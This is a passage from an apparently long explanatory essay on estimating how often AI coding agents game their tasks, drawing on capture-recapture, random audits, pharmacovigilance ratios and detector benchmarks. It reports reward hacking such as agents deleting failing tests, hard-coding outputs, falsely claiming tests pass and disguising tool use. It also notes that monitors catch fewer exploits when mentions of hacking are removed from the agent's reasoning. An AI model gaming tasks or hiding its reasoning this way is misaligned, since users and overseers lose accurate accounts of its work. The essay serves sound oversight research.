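This reasoning is close to circular. If satisfied users rate 10% of the time and 5% of interactions receive a thumbs-up, the quality must be 50%, which is what the developer assumed. The model may not return exactly 50%, because the priors are loose and topics differ. Morandi and Viswanathan defend the shortcut by pointing out that if quality is between 30% and 70%, dissatisfied users must be between 0.9 and 4.7 times as likely to rate as satisfied users, which their loose priors allow. At a quality of 90%, however, dissatisfied users would have to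 be 18 times as likely to rate.

To avoid guessing the quality, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a set of responses that experts have checked.

The simulation also assumes that users always give good answers a thumbs-up and bad ones a thumbs-down, so the only bias is in who rates. Gaming violates this assumption whenever a bad output looks good. Suppose 60% of responses do what users wanted, 20% visibly fail, and 20% are gamed but look fine. If users judge by appearances, they will be satisfied with 80% of responses. Even a perfect correction for who leaves ratings would estimate quality at 80% instead of 60%, because the gamed responses would count as successes.

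The real Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, which suggests that this concern is justified. The method may still be useful for its original purpose of estimating satisfaction, but a developer who used it to track gaming would miss the outputs that had fooled or pleased people.

### Counting the overlap between two channels

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of unreported cases without knowing the reporting rate in advance. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

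Suppose a developer confirms 300 gamed sessions from a bug tracker and 200 from support tickets, and 30 sessions appear in both. The tracker therefore contains 15% of the ticket cases. If it also contains 15% of all cases, there must be 300 / 0.15 = 2,000 in total. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> · *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of cases on the two lists and *m* is the number on both. The developer has seen 470 different cases (300 + 200 − 30), so the estimate implies another 1,530 that neither channel recorded.

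*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies related methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists the assumptions behind the simplest version: the total number of cases doesn't change between the two lists, every case has the same nonzero chance of being recorded, the lists are independent, and their entries are matched without error.

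A gamed output that no user can notice cannot appear on either list. If the model produced 8,000 such outputs in addition to the 2,000 visible ones, the lists and their overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 2,000 although the true total was 10,000.

The lists are also unlikely to be independent, because an obvious problem is more likely to appear on both. Suppose there are 200 obvious cases and 4,800 subtle ones.

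| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gamed sessions | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| On the tracker | 60 (30%) | 240 (5%) | 300 |
| In support tickets | 80 (40%) | 120 (2.5%) | 200 |
| In both | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The totals on the two lists match the first example, so the formula again estimates 2,000 gamed sessions, but the true number is 5,000. This error can occur even if nobody copies reports from one channel to the other. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that lists can become dependent because some cases are easier to record than others. When being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, the method underestimates the total. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that this often happens in public health.

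The estimate can also be too high. A customer who has opened a support ticket may see no reason to post on the tracker too, which reduces the overlap. Missed matches have the same effect. A ticket about wrong postage for heavy parcels and a tracker post about copied test values may describe the same session without anyone realizing it. If staff identify only 15 of the 30 matches, the estimate doubles to 4,000.

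A developer can add a third channel and allow for dependence between each pair of channels, but still has to assume no interaction involving all three. Adding a channel that relies on users also doesn't help count the cases that users can't notice.

An automated detector would produce a better second list because it doesn't rely on users. It could find copied test values in sessions whose users were satisfied. But a trick that is hard for people to notice may also be hard to detect automatically, and then the two lists would still be dependent. A random sample avoids this problem because every session has the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained.

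### What duplicate reports reveal

A single reporting channel can provide some information about missing reports if several people report the same problem. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to measure how quickly New Yorkers report damaged or dangerous street trees to the city. They also proved that, under their model, nobody could separate how often problems occur from how often people report them if the city discarded the duplicates.

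The first report shows that a problem exists, and later reports show how quickly people report such a problem. Suppose 100 trees have fallen, and the city counts further reports about each tree for ten days after its first report. If the city counts 50 in total, the rate is 50 / (100 · 10) = 0.05 reports per tree per day, and the average time from a tree's fall to its first report is 20 days. If the city would clear every fallen tree after 20 days anyway, about 37% of them would never be reported (*e*<sup>−0.05 · 20</sup>). This assumes that people report independently and at a constant rate.

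Liu and colleagues analyzed 81,638 incidents this way, after removing repeated reports by the same caller where they could. For one type of hazardous tree, they estimated an average wait of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. The waits were much longer for problems with roots, sewers or sidewalks, at 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens, partly because much of the damage is underground.

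The researchers tested the method on a tropical storm in August 2020 because they knew roughly when it had damaged the trees. They divided the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the average predicted and actual delays in these groups were strongly correlated (0.88, where 1 is perfect). For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method can therefore be informative about a type of problem even if it is a poor guide to any particular case.

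The researchers also suggest applying the method to software bugs, since many users can encounter the same bug and report it on a public tracker. The method could show how quickly users report a known trick, such as an agent deleting failing tests. If some tricks get a second report within hours and others only after months, the developer should expect to be missing more of the slowly reported kind.

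But this doesn't estimate the prevalence of gaming. Unlike a fallen tree, which blocks everyone's path, the hard-coded postage function belongs to one shop, and only its owner is likely to report it. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in an apartment.

Grouping similar sessions together produces duplicates, but the rate of duplicates depends on both how many sessions are affected and how readily users report the problem. A trick that affects 1,000 sessions a day and that users report in 1% of them generates ten reports a day, the same number as a trick that affects 100 sessions and that users report in 10% of them. Popular posts also prompt people to copy one another's complaints, so the reports may not be independent.

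### Calibrating complaints with a random audit

A random audit can provide the information that complaints lack. As an invented example, suppose the developer still has 1,000,000 sessions and 400 counted reports, each about a different session. Auditors randomly select 200 of the reported sessions and 1,000 of the sessions with no counted report. They check each one carefully enough to establish whether the model gamed its task.

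| | Reported sessions | Unreported sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Found to be gamed | 150 (75%) | 20 (2%) | 170 |
| Estimated gamed sessions | 300 | 19,992 | 20,292 |

The estimated prevalence is 20,292 / 1,000,000, or about 2.0%, with a 95% interval for sampling error of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Complaints identified 300 of the estimated 20,292 gamed sessions, or about 1.5%.

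The developer has to weight the two samples by the size of the groups they came from. Dividing the 170 gamed sessions by the 1,200 audited ones would give 14%, about seven times too high, because the auditors deliberately checked a much larger share of the reported sessions.

Nearly all the information about prevalence comes from the unreported sessions. If all 400 reported sessions were gamed, the estimate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, and if none were, it would fall by 0.03. Finding one more gamed session among the 1,000 unreported ones would raise the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. The audit of reported sessions mainly shows how reliable the complaints are.

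The audit also supplies the missing numbers in the complaint-rate equation. The product *v* · *r* · *k* is 1.5%, the share of gamed sessions that complaints caught. The false-report rate is about 0.0001, based on an estimated 100 mistaken reports in roughly 980,000 honest sessions. The audit doesn't show whether complaints miss so many cases because users don't notice them, don't report them, or write reports that the developer misclassifies, but the developer needs only the product of the three factors to estimate prevalence.

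Complaints must not influence which unreported sessions the auditors check. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million complaints to New York City with about a million official inspections. Inspectors visit some buildings because residents have complained about rats, so those buildings are a poor sample of the city. The researchers therefore tried to keep only the rat inspections in which inspectors had worked through an area block by block.

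On real data, the combined model's predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection results as a complaints-only model's did. It also did better than an inspections-only model, especially when inspections were sparse. Complaints can therefore add information once there are independent checks to calibrate them. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) uses a similar design in public health, with a representative sample, called an anchor stream, to calibrate unrepresentative lists of cases.

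An audit's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its individual verdicts. Yang and colleagues relied on human checks for their 37.24% figure for unfaithful reports. A developer may prefer an automated auditor, but even an accurate one can greatly overestimate how common a rare problem is.

Suppose an automated auditor is as accurate as Yang and colleagues' detector, which flagged 86.98% of unfaithful claims and cleared 97.76% of faithful ones. If the model games 2% of sessions, the auditor correctly flags about 1.7% of all sessions and wrongly flags about 2.2%. The apparent prevalence is 3.9%, nearly twice the true figure.

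The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct this, giving a prevalence of (0.039 − 0.022) / (0.870 − 0.022), or about 0.02. The correction is far more stable than it is for complaints because the denominator is about 0.85 instead of less than 0.02. The developer still needs a sample of human verdicts to measure the auditor's error rates, and that sample must include tricks that the auditor tends to miss.

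### When a calibration expires

After the audit, the developer may hope to estimate prevalence from complaints alone. If the next month brings 600 counted reports per million sessions, the estimated prevalence using the audit's values is about 3.4%. The range is about 2.2% to 5.2%, which reflects only the uncertainty about the share of gamed sessions that lead to complaints.

This estimate assumes that users still notice and report the same share of gamed sessions and that the developer sorts reports the same way. If a new model's gaming is harder to notice and users now report only 0.5% of cases, the same 600 reports correspond to a prevalence of about 10%.

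Correcting an automated judge's errors requires a similar assumption. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 checked examples in each of two test conditions to correct the measured difference between them. The corrected difference could have been anywhere from about −15 to +20 percentage points. More checked examples would have narrowed this range, but the researchers would still have had to assume that the judge made the same kinds of errors on the rest of the data.

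*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that a calibration can carry over from one model to another if the judge's error rates stay the same. That condition is less plausible when the judges are users, because training can change the mix of gamed behavior and therefore the share that users catch.

A calibration should therefore expire when the developer releases a new model or changes its training, tone or system prompt in a way that could affect what users notice. It should also expire after a change to the feedback form or how staff sort reports, a large change in who uses the product or for what, or a wave of publicity. The old audit's estimate is still valid for the period it covered, but the developer can't use the old ratio of complaints to gamed sessions to interpret new complaints.

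A new random audit would show whether the old ratio still holds. But it would also estimate the current prevalence directly, so the developer would no longer need to infer it from the complaint rate. A calibrated complaint rate is most useful between audits, while the model, the users and the reporting system stay much the same.

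## What are complaints good for if they cannot measure prevalence?

A developer can use complaints to discover a problem, reproduce it, decide where to look for more cases and notice that something has changed. None of these uses requires knowing how common the problem is, though some work only if users keep reporting in much the same way.

Of all the uses of complaints, discovering problems requires the fewest assumptions. The probabilities that a user notices a problem (*v*), that the user reports it (*r*) and that the developer recognizes the report (*k*) can all be small and change from month to month, as long as none is zero. Once the developer has a reproducible example, it no longer matters who complained or why. For example, reproducible user reports helped Anthropic find the causes of the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026.

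*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for unknown problems in users' reactions. Language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood is worsening, then consider whether the chatbot did something wrong. In one conversation, the chatbot promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours before it admitted this. In another, it wrote an Excel macro that deleted entire rows, although the request could have meant only certain cells. The user ran the macro and replied that it had deleted all their data. Without that reply, the mistake would have been hard to detect.

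Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, a reviewer would find one in every 25 of these conversations instead of one in every 50. That halves the reading needed to find each violation, but most of the conversations would still contain none.

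Complaints are a good guide to where to look only if gamed sessions are more likely than honest ones to produce a counted report. The share of counted reports that concern gaming is *p* · *v* · *r* · *k* / *c*, which is greater than the prevalence *p* only if *v* · *r* · *k* is greater than the false-report rate, *f*. Flattery can fail to meet this condition, because users may complain more about honest answers than about flattering ones. A developer choosing which of two products to audit also needs *v* · *r* · *k* to be similar for both, or they may choose the one whose users complain more readily.

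The developer can interpret a change in the complaint rate as a change in gaming only if *v* · *r* · *k* and *f* stay about the same over time. But a sudden jump in the rate can justify an investigation even when nobody knows whether they have stayed the same.

### Comparing the mix of complaints

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare the mix of reports about different drugs. If *x*<sub>1</sub> of the *n*<sub>1</sub> reports about one product mention a problem, and *x*<sub>0</sub> of the *n*<sub>0</sub> reports about all other products do, the proportional reporting ratio is

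PRR = (*x*<sub>1</sub> / *n*<sub>1</sub>) / (*x*<sub>0</sub> / *n*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports about a new model, and 60 of them mention false claims of passing tests. Of 5,000 reports about other models, 100 mention such claims. The table also shows how the ratio changes if either group then receives many reports about other problems.

| | New model | Other models | PRR |
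|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 3 |
| 2,000 complaints about the new model's tone added | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 1 |
| 500 reports of false test claims by one older model added instead | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 600 of 5,500 (10.9%) | 0.55 |

The new model's behavior is the same in every row. In the second row, unrelated complaints dilute the reports about false claims. In the third, another model's problem makes the new model look unusually honest. Drug researchers call both effects masking.

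Unlike a simple count, the ratio stays the same if a news story doubles every kind of complaint about the new model. In that case, 120 of 2,000 reports will mention false claims, and the ratio will still be 3. But the ratio reflects a difference in gaming only if users of both models are equally inclined to report false claims rather than other problems, and if the other problems draw a similar number of reports relative to use for both models.

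Masking can be severe. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, found that 49.2% of the reports added to the World Health Organization's database in 2021 concerned only COVID-19 vaccines. Many vaccine reports mentioned muscle pain, which made reports of muscle pain from other drugs stand out less. Including the vaccine reports reduced the number of drugs with a disproportionate share of muscle pain reports from 342 to 193.

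The usual remedy is to remove the competing reports and recalculate the ratio, but this may be only a partial fix. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* found this in US reports of a disease that kills bone tissue. For 34 comparison drugs, the median reporting odds ratio, which is closely related to the PRR, was 0.16. Removing 571,815 reports about the drugs that dominated the data raised it only to 0.44. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't show that a product is unusually safe.

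### What the ratio can support

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats a high ratio as a reason to consider further investigation, starting with the individual reports. According to Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, researchers commonly require a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports and, to help rule out chance, a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The original reports in the example easily qualify, with a chi-square of about 50.

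But a ratio of 3 doesn't mean that false claims are three times as common. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that reports cannot establish how often side effects occur. Cutroneo and colleagues add that a ratio cannot prove causation and advise against using it to compare the safety of drugs. The EMA notes that the ratios correlate with risks measured in other studies, but Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlation as weak to moderate and limited to certain kinds of reactions.

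Two other practices from drug safety could help AI developers. EMA recommends keeping a short list of events that reviewers examine regardless of the statistics. An AI developer's list might include agents deleting failing tests. The agency also suggests combining categories that people making reports couldn't be expected to tell apart. "The tests don't really pass" and "it said it was finished, but it wasn't" may describe the same problem, and putting them in separate categories could hide a pattern.

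### Turning a complaint into a measurement

Suppose a user writes, "It keeps saying the tests pass when they don't." The developer first has to turn this complaint into a definition, such as "the agent says the tests passed, but the log contains no successful run after its last edit." The definition should also cover borderline cases, such as an agent that ran only three of ten tests.

Otherwise reliable detectors can fail on ambiguous cases. Gabor and colleagues found that the two models with perfect scores on EvilGenie's clearly specified problems each made four errors on the 18 programs written for ambiguous problems. In some of these problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, so it was hard to say what counted as gaming.

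The developer then builds a detector. A simple program can search the log for test results, and a language model can recognize the many ways an agent might claim success. Instructions that list known types of false claim can help the model find more of them, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in Yang and colleagues' study.

Next, people label a sample of sessions to measure how often the detector misses cases and how often it raises false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the Rogan–Gladen correction and proposes a way to allocate the labeling to narrow that interval.

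The error rates have to be in the same unit as the final measurement. Zhang and colleagues warn that their correction is only a rough illustration because they measured missed defects by type but applied the result to individual turns. Detection rates can differ greatly between units. If a detector catches 60% of false claims, and catches each one independently, it will flag about 94% of sessions that contain three of them (1 − 0.4³).

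Finally, the developer runs the detector on a random sample of traffic and corrects the result. In its goblin investigation, OpenAI took some of these steps, going from a vague complaint about tone to counting particular words.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method for use before a release. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, replaces the old model's response with one from the new model, and measures how often the new responses show each of 20 kinds of undesired behavior. In tests that drew on about 1.3 million conversations, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate after release. For a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, that would mean a prediction of 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger, and the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000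 messages.

This approach can also find problems that nobody has reported. OpenAI says an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed "calculator hacking" before release. In this form of reward hacking, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search. Users who got the right answer would have had little reason to complain.

### How well detectors recognize gaming

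RH-Detect (Quan et al., October 2026) tested how well six general-purpose language models could identify gaming in 5,021 examples from six sources. Qwen 3.5 Flash did best overall. Given a random gamed example and a random honest one, it would rate the gamed one as more suspicious about 96% of the time.

The table shows accuracy on each source for the five models tested on all of them. MALT and TRACE contain long sessions in which agents use tools, so they are closer to a coding agent's work than most of the other examples.

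| Detector | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on other sources | Honest examples wrongly flagged, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 80.2% | 96.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.5% | 95.9% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.2% | 91.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 88.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83.0% | 73.6% | 35.3% |

The first four models also caught a share of the gamed examples that was 25 to 28 percentage points smaller in MALT and TRACE. The sources differ in many ways, including length and labeling method, so tool use may not be the cause. More capable models may do better. But a developer can't assume that a detector's error rates on one collection will hold on another.

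If a model games only 2% of sessions, more than half of a detector's flags would be wrong even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table. The developer can correct the overall estimate for false alarms, but can't treat each flag as a confirmed case.

Training a detector on known tricks may not prepare it for new ones. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth, then repeated this for each source. The model improved on five of them, but on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks, its probability of ranking a gamed example above an honest one fell from about 87% to 73%.

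### Better ways to collect reports

Developers can also improve the reports themselves, most simply by asking randomly chosen users whether they noticed a problem instead of waiting for volunteers. The table uses the earlier example, in which experts account for 5% of interactions and the model games 2% of interactions with experts and non-experts alike. Its figures hold if everyone asked replies honestly.

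| Per million interactions | Experts | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed interactions | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Voluntary reports | 120 | 38 | 158 |
| Reports if the developer asks about every interaction | 600 | 3,800 | 4,400 |
| Reports if users also make a check that reveals 90% of gaming | 900 | 17,100 | 18,000 |

Asking a random sample of users would give about the same proportions as asking everyone. Asking makes *r* equal to 1 for both groups, so the experts' share of reports falls from 76% to 14%. But however many people the developer asked, it would still estimate the prevalence at 0.44% instead of 2%, because most users noticed nothing. In practice some users won't reply, and if those who had problems are more likely to reply, the reporting bias returns.

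The last row shows why it helps to ask about specific facts. The developer could ask the shop owner to enter a parcel that isn't in the tests and compare the price with the courier's tariff. This raises *v* because it prompts the owner to make the right check. However, it takes more of the owner's time, and the developer has to know which trick to look for.

Attaching the session log to a report raises *k*, especially if the log includes the agent's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged sessions in which agents had exploited flaws in their tasks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest sessions, it caught 82% of the exploits with the full session, 62% after researchers removed explicit mentions of hacking from the reasoning, and 44% with only the agent's actions and their results. A report that includes only the finished code would usually give the developer even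 less evidence.

A feedback form can also have separate questions about whether the work was correct and whether the model's manner was annoying. In the PRR example, this would keep the 2,000 complaints about tone out of the comparison. Even if users filed 200 of them as task failures, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.5 rather than to 1.

Logs and conversation searches can expose private information. A coding session can contain a company's unreleased code, and a search for conversations in which people become upset is likely to find some of the most personal ones. Both OpenAI projects used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it. For its deployment simulations, OpenAI also removed identifying information automatically and published only aggregate results. Excluding people who opt out also limits the data, since they may use the product differently.

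Outside auditors usually can't see private conversations. OpenAI tested its simulation method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Auditors can therefore use public data for a rough check.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A lack of complaints is good evidence against a problem only if users would probably have noticed and reported it. If *n* sessions produce no counted reports of gaming, the highest prevalence that remains plausible is roughly

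*p*<sub>max</sub> = 3 / (*n* · *v* · *r* · *k*)

At this prevalence the developer would expect three reports, and the chance of receiving none would be about 5%. The table applies the formula to 100,000 sessions without a report.

| | Obvious trick | Subtle trick |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice a problem (*v*) | 50% | 1% |
| Users report what they notice (*r*) | 2% | 2% |
| Developer recognizes the report (*k*) | 80% | 50% |
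| Chance of no reports if the model games 1% of sessions | 0.03% | 90% |
| Highest plausible prevalence | 0.4% | 30% |

A lack of complaints nearly rules out a prevalence of 1% for the obvious trick, but it provides almost no evidence about the subtle one. If auditors could reliably recognize either trick and found no cases in just 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, the highest plausible prevalence would be about 0.3%.

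A developer can make silence more informative by measuring *v* · *r* · *k*. For example, they could recruit volunteers, give some of them code with hard-coded answers during ordinary work, and count how many send a report that staff then file correctly. Volunteers who know about the experiment will probably be more alert than other users, so the result is best treated as an upper limit. If 1 in 100 planted cases leads to a correctly filed report, the rate among ordinary users is probably lower, which would make their silence even weaker evidence.
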